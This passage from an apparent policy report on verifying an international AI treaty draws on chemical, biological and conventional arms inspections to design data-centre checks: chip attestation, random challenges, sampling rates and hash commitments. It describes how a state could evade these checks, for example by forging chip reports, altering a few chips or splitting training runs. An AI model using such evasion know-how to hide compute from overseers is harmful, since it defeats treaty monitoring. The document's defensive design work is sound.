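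FDD's recommendations do not include requesting a challenge inspection, although one seems an obvious way to test such claims. FDD wants the United States to seek a formal finding against Iran, suspend its rights in the OPCW, tighten sanctions and, if necessary, use force. The ultimatum that would start a suspension needs 28 votes in the Council, whereas a challenge inspection would go ahead if as few as 11 members declined to stop it. The voting rules therefore do not explain why Iran's critics prefer other measures. FDD expects Iran to almost certainly refuse access to investigators looking into alleged attacks on protesters, and it probably expects no better from a challenge inspection.

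Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so it cannot request an inspection. In June 2025 it bombed a research complex where it said Iran was developing chemical weapons. The bombing may have delayed a weapons programme, but it also made it much harder to establish what the complex had contained.

### The case for an inspection in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons during its civil war. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a residential building in Douma and killed about 43 people. A week later, American, British and French forces attacked three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one of the sites, a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus.

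Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. If they were sure enough about Barzah to bomb it, they could have given the OPCW its coordinates. They also had plenty of evidence that did not come from spies, since victims had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks. Greengarden counts 12 Council members, including the United States, that had supported the strikes, and concludes that the Council probably would not have stopped the request.

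Syria had far more warning under routine procedures. In January 2017 the OPCW announced an inspection of Barzah ten days ahead. Syria postponed it for security reasons, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the announcement. Inspectors found no listed chemicals or suspicious activity on that visit or on another in November, and staff at Barzah said they made medicines. Greengarden points out that Syria had time to move things, that the first team did not see every area, and that the centre could have held chlorine.

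In principle, a challenge inspection would have been quicker. If inspectors had landed on the morning of 9 April, the deadline for access would have fallen on 13 April, the day before the missile strikes. The war makes this schedule doubtful. Danger kept the OPCW team investigating the Douma attack out of the town until almost a week after it reached Syria. Syria could also have refused access or delayed it until the deadline, and five days is long enough to remove a few cylinders.

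Greengarden replies that chemicals are hard to remove completely. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it reacts with wood, textiles and concrete and leaves compounds that inspectors can detect later. Samples taken in an Iraqi village more than four years after an attack still contained traces of sarin and mustard gas. Such traces make a late chemical inspection worthwhile, but an AI training run leaves nothing comparable. Chlorine traces would not necessarily have settled the question at Barzah, since a medical laboratory can have innocent reasons to keep chlorine.

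Nobody requested a challenge inspection after 2018 either. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and rebels later overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. Stricker and Koblentz report that in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical weapons from Assad's time. Greengarden was therefore right that Syria still had weapons to find, but the new government helped find them, and inspectors facing Assad's officials for 84 hours might have missed them.

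### Deterrence or disuse

The power to request a challenge inspection may deter violations even though no member has used it. A government that decides against building a secret weapons plant because inspectors might come leaves no record of its decision. Israel's behaviour is some indirect evidence that states take the power seriously. According to FDD, Israel has not ratified the Convention partly because another member could request an inspection of its sensitive nuclear facilities. The threat of an inspection may also encourage states to answer questions in private, although it is hard to separate this effect from their ordinary wish for good relations.

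Other evidence suggests that the power to request a challenge inspection has lost much of its force. Researchers cited by Greengarden documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian war and attributed about 98% of them to the government, which was a member of the Convention for most of that time. The possibility of such an inspection did not deter the government. Tucker argued that every year of disuse makes a first request "more politically charged" and leads others to demand more proof from the accuser.

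The deterrence model that Cankaya applies to AI treaties shows why disuse matters. Here the chance of detection, p, is the chance that somebody requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspection finds the violation. Suppose inspectors would find a violation half the time, and a state gains 10 from cheating but loses 100 if exposed. If the chance of a request is 30%, p is 15% and the expected loss is 15, so the state is deterred. If the chance of a request is 2%, p is 1% and the expected loss is 1, so the state cheats. It would still cheat if inspectors never missed a violation, because the expected loss would rise only to 2.

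Practice inspections keep the procedure usable. The OPCW completed a trial inspection in the United States in 2001, and Greengarden also mentions exercises in 2011 and, at an American military base, in 2019. These exercises showed that negotiating the perimeter is one of the hardest parts. Participants in the 2011 exercise expected a real host to feel "very offended" and thought it would most likely be uncooperative. Such exercises train inspectors and let hosts practise protecting their secrets. They cannot show whether a government would make a real accusation or whether the accused would let inspectors in, because their hosts have agreed to take part.

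The two readings may apply to different states. A government that values its reputation and has secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, as Israel does, has reason to fear even a small chance of an inspection. A government fighting for survival with the backing of powerful allies, as Syria's was, has much less to lose. An AI treaty would need to deter states that expect a very large gain from cheating, so Syria is the more worrying precedent.

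By late 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Under Part X, a state considering a challenge inspection may first ask the Director-General whether the Secretariat could act on a request immediately, and in December the answer might have been no.

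## Inspection records from conventional arms, biological weapons, Iraq and Syria

No country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but European armies inspected each other thousands of times after the Cold War, often at short notice. Inspectors have also searched for biological weapons in Iraq and chemical weapons in Syria, and both governments lied to them. These inspections give treaty designers better evidence than the unused challenge procedure does.

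### Tanks and troops in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters. The Vienna Document, also from 1990, commits the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to exchange information about their forces and announce large exercises, but does not limit weapons.

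The CFE treaty and the Vienna Document both let states inspect each other without going through an international agency. The table draws on the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the CFE rules, *Protocol on Inspection*, and the 1999 version of the Vienna Document published by CVCE (2005), a research centre in Luxembourg.

| | Place | Notice before arrival in the country | Time on site | Right to refuse | Yearly limit |
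|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE, declared site | A military site the host has listed | 36 hours | 48 hours | None | 15% of the host's listed units and facilities, after the first years |
| CFE, challenge | Any area of up to 65 square kilometres | 36 hours | 24 hours | Yes | 23% of the number of declared-site inspections, and counted within it |
| Vienna Document, inspection | An area with a large military activity, known or suspected | 36 hours | 48 hours | Only if the quota is full or an emergency prevents the visit | 3, with 1 from any one state |
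| Vienna Document, evaluation visit | A listed unit at its base | 5 days | 12 hours | Only for short periods when the unit is unavailable | 1 for every 60 units, up to 15 |

Under the CFE rules, a country with 400 listed units and facilities had to accept up to 60 inspections a year, of which up to 13 could be challenge inspections. If ten of the 400 were hiding extra tanks, inspectors who picked 60 at random would have had about an 81% chance of visiting at least one.

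The host learned from the 36-hour notice that inspectors were coming, but not where they would go. The team named the site between one and 16 hours after it landed. It then had to reach a declared site within nine hours, unless the terrain was difficult. For a challenge inspection, the host had two hours to accept or refuse and nine more to bring the team to the area. A host could therefore know the location for as little as 11 hours before inspectors arrived. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can know the location of an undeclared site for up to five days before inspectors get inside.

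The CFE Treaty made challenge inspections easy to request and easy to refuse. The inspecting state did not have to explain its suspicion or submit evidence. A host that refused had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty, and the inspectors could name another place without using any of their quota. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the host may not refuse an inspection, but the request is a formal accusation.

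The size of the weapons also made the CFE rules easier to accept. Inspectors had no right to enter a building if none of its entrances was more than two metres wide, because a tank would not fit through them. A host could cover secret equipment, but had to say how many limited weapons, if any, were under the cover. These rules protected most military secrets without hindering inspectors much. A door-width rule would be useless for AI chips, since a full rack of them fits through an ordinary door.

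States carried out some 6,000 CFE inspections through 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. That is about one a day after the treaty entered into force in 1992. The OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres* reports around 150 inspections and evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document. At that rate, specialised military offices handled the visits, which rarely made the news.

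Disputes over inspection did not end the CFE Treaty. Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that the treaty's limits assumed two opposing alliances, one of which had dissolved before the treaty took effect. The members agreed on a revised version in 1999, but NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections. It formally left on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced its own suspension the same day. By then the treaty had helped destroy between 50,000 and more than 70,000 weapons, depending on the period counted.

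An AI treaty could become outdated in the same way, and faster, because its limit on training operations would need repeated revision as algorithms improved. If the parties cannot agree on a new limit, a state may stop admitting inspectors for reasons unrelated to the inspections.

The Vienna Document lasted longer, and Russia's preparations for invading Ukraine tested it. Its members must admit observers to exercises with more than 13,000 troops. Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* reports that NATO states accused Russia of dividing large exercises into smaller ones to stay below that number. A state could similarly evade a limit on training runs by reporting one large run as several small ones.

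In May 2021, after a build-up of troops near Ukraine, Russia let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions. In January 2022 it declined a Latvian request to inspect two other regions, reportedly citing Covid-19. The Vienna Document excuses a host that cannot receive inspectors because of circumstances beyond its control, but does not say who decides whether the excuse is genuine. In February, Russia missed a 48-hour deadline to explain its troop movements and stayed away from the meetings Ukraine had requested, then invaded on 24 February.

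Davis concludes that the Vienna Document drew attention to the build-up but could not stop the attack. Zagorski (2024) describes the document as no longer operational because of the war.

Frequent use seems to have made inspection politically routine. Russia admitted the Swiss team during a serious crisis, and Latvia could request an inspection without first persuading an international council. This routine did not prevent a government that had decided to go to war from refusing, but Russia's refusal, a month before the invasion, was itself a warning. The refusal was easier to interpret because Russia had accepted a similar request eight months earlier.

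However, a state that has received three inspections in a calendar year may refuse all further requests under the Vienna Document until January. The 1999 text does not prevent three friendly governments from using up this quota in the spring. The CFE Treaty reduced this risk by limiting how often members of the same alliance could inspect each other.

### Biological weapons and the failed protocol

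Biological weapons are much closer to AI than tanks are, since tanks are easy to count and have no civilian use. A fermenter, the steel vessel in which microbes grow, can produce vaccine one week and anthrax the next, and staff can sterilise it with steam in between. Small quantities also matter more than they do with tanks or chemicals. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can have about a million descendants after ten hours, so a state with a vial of bacteria and a factory does not need a stockpile.

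The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected violations.

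On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said no amendment could make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because too many ordinary laboratories and factories could make a weapon and most would never appear in a declaration. They also argued that visits would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and that the protocol could weaken export controls.

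The objection about secrets was serious. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and an inspector could carry that strain out on a swab. A chemical sample may reveal a formula, but a competitor would still have to build the process, whereas a sample of a living strain is a working copy of the most valuable part of the process. A copy of an AI model's weights is likewise a working copy of the most valuable part of the system. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to shape its inspections, but the main association of American drug companies opposed routine random visits.

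An American experiment supported the argument that inspectors would miss small plants. In Project Bacchus, which became public in September 2001, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a team buy equipment on the open market and build a small biological production plant in Nevada. The team made harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, and its purchases did not reveal the project. The experiment also showed why other countries wanted visits, because a state that discovered the plant could reasonably have suspected a weapons programme.

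Supporters of the protocol replied that visits did not have to find every violation. A state required to explain its largest and most suitable sites would have to move forbidden work to worse ones, at greater cost and with more risk of a leak. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had helped to weaken the visits and then criticised them as weak. Both complaints can be true, since each restriction that protected companies also made cheating harder to detect.

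Other countries also made agreement difficult. Russia wanted the protocol to define biological weapons by lists of microbes and permitted quantities, which many Western states opposed because a permitted quantity of them can multiply overnight. Several developing countries wanted fewer export controls in return for accepting inspections. But the American decision ended the negotiations. At a conference that December, the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the delegates adjourned for a year.

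The talks resumed in a different form after a conference in 2022 created a working group to strengthen the Convention, including its verification. SIPRI (2026), the yearbook summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the group moved from general debate to drafting in 2025, but that procedural deadlock prevented it from adopting a substantive report at the end of the year. The annual meeting of the Convention's 190 members also failed to reach consensus on substantive matters. The United States encouraged countries to join its initiative that would use AI to help verify the ban. Twenty-four years after they nearly had a text, the members are still discussing what kind of verification they want.

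### The American, British and Russian visits

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already tried visits without waiting for a protocol. The Soviet Union had run a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Convention, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts toured four Soviet sites in January 1991, and Soviet experts visited American sites that December.

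In September 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme, the three governments agreed on a more ambitious arrangement. Each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow once the governments had negotiated the rules. American and British teams went to Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants of the drug company Pfizer.

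The visits rarely settled anything. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, the visitors saw hardened bunkers and equipment for growing viruses in far more eggs than a vaccine plant seemed to need. Their hosts said the equipment was for vaccines. Russian visitors became suspicious of one of the Pfizer plants, in Indiana, because it stood on the site of a factory that the US Army had built in the Second World War to make biological weapons. Visitors could tell from old or oversized equipment that a site could make weapons or once had, but not what its owners intended.

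The arrangement lapsed because the three governments never agreed on how to visit military sites. Russia kept its main military biological institutes closed, though these were the sites the other two most wanted to see. It also insisted on strict reciprocity, so every demand for access brought a matching demand from the other side. The talks faded in the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has formally judged that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

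An AI treaty that began with commercial data centres and left military ones for later could stall at the same point. The reference case is also harder because a government can move a training run from a civilian site to a military one by sending a file.

### Al Hakam

The United Nations had much more power in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and said economic sanctions would stay until it did. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), could go anywhere, take samples, remove documents and question officials. Even with these powers, which no state would accept in a voluntary treaty, UNSCOM needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

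Iraq's main biological weapons factory was Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Inspectors first visited it in the autumn of 1991 and were told that it made protein for animal feed. They noticed that the buildings stood unusually far apart and that the site had bunkers and heavy security, which seemed excessive for a feed plant. But they found no weapons, and the fermenters fit the cover story. Iraq later said it had already disposed of its biological agents that summer.

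UNSCOM then set up long-term monitoring. Its staff tagged fermenters and other equipment so that Iraq could not move them unnoticed, installed cameras that sent pictures to a centre in Baghdad, and visited repeatedly. By the spring of 1995 the system was working at Al Hakam, where it would have made a restart of weapons production difficult to hide. However, Iraq had produced its anthrax and botulinum toxin there before the cameras arrived, so the cameras recorded a plant making ordinary biological products.

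Purchasing records revealed what the cameras could not. Microbes need a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and UNSCOM asked foreign governments and suppliers how much Iraq had bought. The answer was about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone. Iraqi hospitals, which use the medium to diagnose infections, needed less than 200 kilograms a year by Iraq's own figures:

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years

The medium keeps for only about five years. It had also come in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packages because an opened container soon spoils. Iraq said the Ministry of Health had ordered too much by mistake, and that rioters had destroyed much of the medium after the war. Inspectors found a large part of the medium in storage, but about 17 tonnes were missing.

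UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had probably used the missing medium to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that Al Hakam had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a farm where boxes of documents had supposedly just been found. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

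The purchasing records worked as evidence because several foreign companies held copies that Iraq could not alter. Chip makers' sales records could provide similar evidence for an AI treaty, except where a state makes its own chips and so controls the records too. Inspectors could also estimate how much growth medium Iraq needed for civilian use, but nobody can estimate a country's civilian need for chips as confidently.

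Missing material can mislead as well. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to declare some 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Blix did not claim that this anthrax existed, but the American and British governments cited such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in March. American investigators later found no stockpile and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its weapons in the early 1990s without keeping records good enough to prove it. A treaty body that found 2,000 chips missing from a register would likewise have to judge whether the gap came from a hidden data centre or bad bookkeeping.

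In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera network and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Inspectors had left Iraq by then. Iraq had long accused them of spying, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. They also explain why a state would want to examine any device a rival proposed to install in its data centres, even one that seemed only to count or record.

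### The sealed cameras in Syria

In 2013 the OPCW accepted camera images in place of a visit. Syria, which had just joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, had declared 23 sites connected with its chemical weapons, and inspectors reached 21 of them by late October. The other two were too dangerous to visit, though Syria said it had moved their equipment to sites the inspectors had visited, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *All Syria chemical weapons placed under seal*.

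One of the two was near Aleppo. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Further progress made by the team* (2013) reports that inspectors gave sealed cameras to Syrian personnel, who filmed the site according to the team's instructions. The mission then authenticated the exact location and time of the recording. The pictures showed a building with heavy battle damage that Syria had evidently dismantled and abandoned long before, as it had declared. On 6 November the mission counted the site as verified, which brought the total to 22.

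A press report, *Inspectors in Syria have only one site* (2013), adds that inspectors always knew where the cameras were, that nobody could edit the footage, and that the OPCW compared it with satellite images and other data. It also reports the OPCW's claim that supervising the Syrian camera crew ruled out any mistake or deception.

That claim was too strong. The seals and location data were good evidence that the pictures came from the right place at the right time, but they couldn't show what had been there a month earlier or what lay outside the frame. The OPCW's conclusion was still reasonable, because satellite images gave an independent view of the building and inspectors had seen the equipment that Syria said it had moved. The OPCW also only needed to determine whether a ruined building was still in use.

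The sealed camera resembles an attested chip. The party under inspection operates the device, the verifier relies on it to reject false data, and it produces an authentic record of one declared place. The main difference is that the OPCW supplied the cameras and could examine them afterwards, whereas under most attestation proposals the prover owns and keeps the chips.

The problem in Syria was the list of sites. An accurate film of site 22 could not reveal a site that Syria had left out, just as a valid report from one chip cannot reveal an undeclared chip. By the beginning of November 2013, inspectors had sealed all of the more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons Syria had declared, and Syria had disabled all the production equipment it had declared. Ships took the chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014. SIPRI notes that the programme was thought to have been eliminated by 2016, but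 that OPCW investigations later proved Syria had not complied.

The OPCW began to doubt Syria's declaration soon after receiving it, and in 2014 it created a Declaration Assessment Team to examine gaps and inconsistencies. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW at the time, writes in the foreword to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021) that the Convention did not specifically provide for such a team but that the team served the treaty's purpose. The team interviewed Syrian officials, compared documents, and took samples, some of which contained chemicals that Syria's account did not explain. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times. By 2024 the team had identified 26 problems and resolved seven of them.

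Like UNSCOM in its work on growth medium, the team looked for places where two pieces of evidence disagreed, then asked the Syrian government to explain. This method can show that a declaration is false without showing where the missing weapons are. Syria faced no sanctions comparable to Iraq's that it could end by answering fully, and Russia protected it in the Security Council, so it could keep giving partial answers for a decade.

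Instructions to leave evidence alone also failed when no inspector was there to enforce them. After the attack on Douma in 2018, the OPCW examined two chlorine cylinders and told Syria not to open, move or alter them without the OPCW's written consent. In 2021 Syria reported that an air attack had destroyed both cylinders at a site about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them. The OPCW could establish that somebody had moved the cylinders, but it could no longer examine them.

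After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate fully with the OPCW. In early 2025 the organisation said it had information about more than 100 further sites that may have been part of the chemical weapons programme, over four times as many as Syria had declared in 2013. Some may be irrelevant, and looting or bombing may have destroyed the evidence at others. But the weapons that inspectors confirmed in May 2026 show that Assad's declaration was incomplete.

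## How attestation and site access could work together

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see what they are computing. A chip can report what software it has loaded, but a state may be able to forge the report, and a chip missing from the register sends no report at all. A treaty could use each kind of evidence where the other is weak. Shih and colleagues also see different verification approaches as complementary.

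Inspectors might manage without attestation, but data centres might have to close. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that wider physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, though some would need large investments in equipment. But David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as a non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better technical tools would let the data centres reopen. In the reference case, data centres stay open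 throughout, so inspectors also need evidence from the chips.

Suppose one of the two states declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers, and a treaty body with staff from both states checks it. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in Gloria Z's example, and the state must declare any training run above 10²⁴ operations.

### A count that the chips confirm

Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips and then monitoring them. Inspectors could start immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras require no new technology.

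Attestation makes it harder to cheat on a chip count. Suppose sales records show that a state bought 100,000 chips, and it wants to hide half of them. It could show inspectors 50,000 in one hall, move them overnight and show them again in another. If each chip has to sign a random number with its own key while an inspector watches, the chips in the second hall will use keys that inspectors already recorded in the first. Empty casings would also fail this test because they can't sign anything.

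The count also covers chips that would never send a report. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes comparing the leading chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then checking satellite images and electricity use for signs of undeclared sites. If the records showed 5,000 more chips than the declared sites held, the treaty body would know how many to ask about, though the gap would not prove that a hidden data centre exists.

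Inspectors then seal the servers and install cameras at the doors and along the aisles. The physical attacks on attestation require attaching equipment inside the server, so a good seal makes them riskier. The state would want the cameras pointed away from screens.

Every data centre also sends out broken parts. If 5% of the chips failed each year, about 14 would leave the building every day, and each removal would be a chance to divert a working chip. Inspectors can watch the entrances and test some of the discarded chips, but a technician might still carry a working chip past them in a toolbox. That chip would miss its next report, so the treaty body would learn of the loss within a day, unless the state had copied the chip's key.

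### Daily reports and false alarms

A site visit reveals little about what a server does afterwards, so regular reports are used to cover the time between visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor can notice the delay without learning the content of the chip's work.

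Attestation requests should also come at unpredictable times. Suppose the operator uses all 100,000 chips for secret training for 14 minutes a day, about 1% of the time. If each chip gets one request a day, about 1,000 requests will arrive during the secret training. The operator will miss the deadlines for those requests, provided that a chip cannot train and answer at the same time and the answer is due before anyone could restart the agreed software.

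A state that can forge reports could answer requests in time, but it would have to forge reports for all 100,000 chips. It would be more practical to alter a small group, say 100 chips, and forge only their reports. No number of requests would expose that group, so inspectors have to look for those chips in the building.

Honest chips will sometimes fail too. If one report in a million contains a false mismatch, the treaty body should expect

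100,000 chips × 365 days ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 36 false alarms a year

A country with 10 million chips would have ten false alarms a day. Real violations are presumably much rarer. If cheating set off one true alarm every ten years at this data centre, only about one in 365 of its alarms would be real.

A second request to the same chip would clear up most false mismatches. If the faults are independent, this data centre would see two false mismatches in a row only about once in 27,000 years. But the faults are often not independent, because one bad firmware update can make a thousand servers report the wrong hash on the same morning. The state would therefore have to announce updates in advance and agree on the new reference values.

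The treaty body can also watch the monthly total, which would average three. A total of ten or more would happen by chance about once in 75 years, so the body could reasonably ask for an explanation at ten, although a careful cheat could try to keep the total at nine.

### How many servers to open

During physical checks, inspectors pick servers at random, examine the seals and look for added equipment. They also connect a cable to each server themselves and use it to have a chip in the server sign a fresh random number. This makes it harder for the operator to pass the request to a genuine chip elsewhere. Belfield suggests that inspection results should match the site's usage reports.

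The formula for sampling records, P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, also works for chips if every check is reliable. Here P is the probability of finding at least one altered chip, f is the share of chips the state has altered, and n is the number of checks.

| Altered chips | Time they need for 10²⁴ operations | Chance that 300 checks find one | Chance that 3,000 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 12 days | 95% | Almost 100% |
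| 100 (0.1%) | 116 days | 26% | 95% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3.2 years | 3% | 26% |

A larger group of altered chips finishes its run sooner but is easier to find, and the two effects cancel out. The chance of missing every altered chip is roughly e⁻ᶠⁿ, which falls to 5% when f × n is 3. For a 95% chance of discovery before the run reaches the threshold, inspectors therefore need

checks per second = 3 × number of chips × speed of each chip ÷ threshold

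The required rate of checks does not depend on the share f. At this data centre, inspectors need to make 0.0003 checks per second, or 26 a day, whether the state has altered ten chips or a thousand. Halfway through the run, the chance of discovery is already about 78%. A site with a million chips would need 260 checks a day. If an altered chip passed half of all checks, inspectors would have to do twice as many.

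Inspectors would also have to spread their checks over different servers. With eight chips in each server, a state would probably put its 100 altered chips into 13 servers. If inspectors tested about 300 chips by checking all eight in each of 38 servers, their chance of finding an altered one would be only about 4%. Testing one chip in each of 300 servers would raise that chance to 26%. Inspectors should choose each server at the last moment, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could restore that server first.

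Daily reports can help inspectors choose which servers to open. Suppose 250 servers stand out because they restart often or answer slowly. If at least one of them has been altered, inspectors who open all 250 will find it, whereas opening 250 servers at random would give them a 23% chance of finding an altered one. Some checks should stay random, since a state that forges its reports will try to make them look normal.

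The software attacks on AMD processors would leave nothing for inspectors to see inside the server. To catch this cheating, the treaty body would need evidence from outside the processor, such as records from a network tap.

### Records the state can no longer rewrite

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can know which undeclared site will be inspected for up to five days before inspectors get inside. An operator can restart a server with different software in minutes. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights to another building takes 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. If the original is on an encrypted disk, deleting the key makes the original unreadable almost at once. Even the 11 hours possible under the CFE Treaty would give an operator far too much time to hide evidence, and no inspector could travel fast enough to prevent this.

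The state therefore has to commit to its records before it knows that anyone will ask for them. Each minute, the data centre would hash its latest job logs, attestation reports and camera images, and send the treaty body a single number that depends on all of them. If A, B, C and D are the hashes of four records, the number is

H( H(A ‖ B) ‖ H(C ‖ D) )

Suppose inspectors later ask for the third record. The state gives them that record, along with D and H(A ‖ B). They compute C from the record, combine it with the other two values and check that the result matches the number they already have. They never see the other three records. For a batch of a million records, the state would need to supply only 20 extra hashes. Each record should contain a secret random value, because otherwise the treaty body could guess likely entries and hash them to see whether they match.

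The interval between commitments limits how much the state can rewrite after it receives notice. This data centre can perform 3.6 × 10²³ operations in an hour, more than a third of the threshold, but only 6 × 10²¹ in a minute.

Committing to a log prevents a state from changing it later without detection, but the state can write a false log and commit to it within a minute. Inspectors can check the log against electricity bills, repair records and what the staff say, and have samples of the work rerun. To avoid being caught, the state would have to keep all of these consistent for months without knowing which day the inspectors would choose.

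### What should trigger a challenge inspection

Cankaya proposed agreed steps for responding to anomalies but did not design them. One possible series is:

| Evidence | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| A mismatch that disappears on a second request | The treaty body logs it |
| A repeated mismatch, a broken seal or a missing chip | Inspectors examine the server the same day |
| Ten mismatches in a month, or a record that does not fit its commitment | The state opens selected records, and inspectors question staff |
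| Strong evidence of an undeclared site, or refusal of an earlier step | Challenge inspection |

The early steps let a state explain a fault before anyone accuses it. If the state cannot explain the fault, the treaty body has evidence it can show to other governments without exposing a spy.

The first evidence of a site the state has never disclosed has to come from other sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for hardware. The first group matters most for undisclosed sites. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies combine data on chip purchases and power consumption with public information and tips from whistleblowers.

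The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside hardware mechanisms, as a way for employees to confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 18% with 20 people and about 87% with 200. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government would pick loyal staff and threaten the rest. Baker and colleagues want reports to be private and narrow in scope, which should better protect the employer's legitimate secrets.

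Committed records make a whistleblower's job easier. If an engineer reports only that something odd happened in one hall during the second week of March, inspectors know enough to choose which records to open, so the engineer does not need to smuggle out a document.

Random checks can also protect intelligence sources. If the verifier may pick 26 servers a day without giving reasons, it can include two that a spy has identified, and the host will not know which two. A treaty could extend this to whole sites by allowing a yearly quota of unexplained visits, like the quotas in the CFE Treaty, and requiring evidence only for visits beyond it. A government could then act on a weak suspicion without making a public accusation, which CWC members have avoided for 29 years.

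How many visits to allow is partly a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

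Daley expects similar arguments over AI. Opponents of a treaty can present every imaginable way to evade it as proof that nobody can verify it, and some of their technical points will be correct. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warn against designing verification around the worst case and say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. The 95% in the sampling formula is a choice about how much certainty to require, and negotiators who insisted on 99.9% would need 60 checks a day instead of 26.

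### Managed access in a data centre

Once inside, inspectors can learn a good deal without reading a model or its data.

| Question | What inspectors could see | What the host would shield |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Racks, serial numbers and a signed reply from each chip | The names of customers and military users |
| Could they train a large model together? | Fast network cables, switches, power supply and cooling | Detailed designs of the company's own equipment |
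| What have they been doing? | Times and sizes of jobs, and selected records | Weights, training data, source code and customers' questions |
| Do the staff agree with the records? | Interviews about the suspected run | Unrelated projects |

At a declared site, an agreed program could examine the shielded material in a TEE or an isolated room and release only the answer. An undeclared site has no earlier commitments, so inspectors may find only machines with empty disks. Even then, a signed reply from each chip identifies it, which lets the treaty body trace it to a sale or discover that the register lists it in another city.

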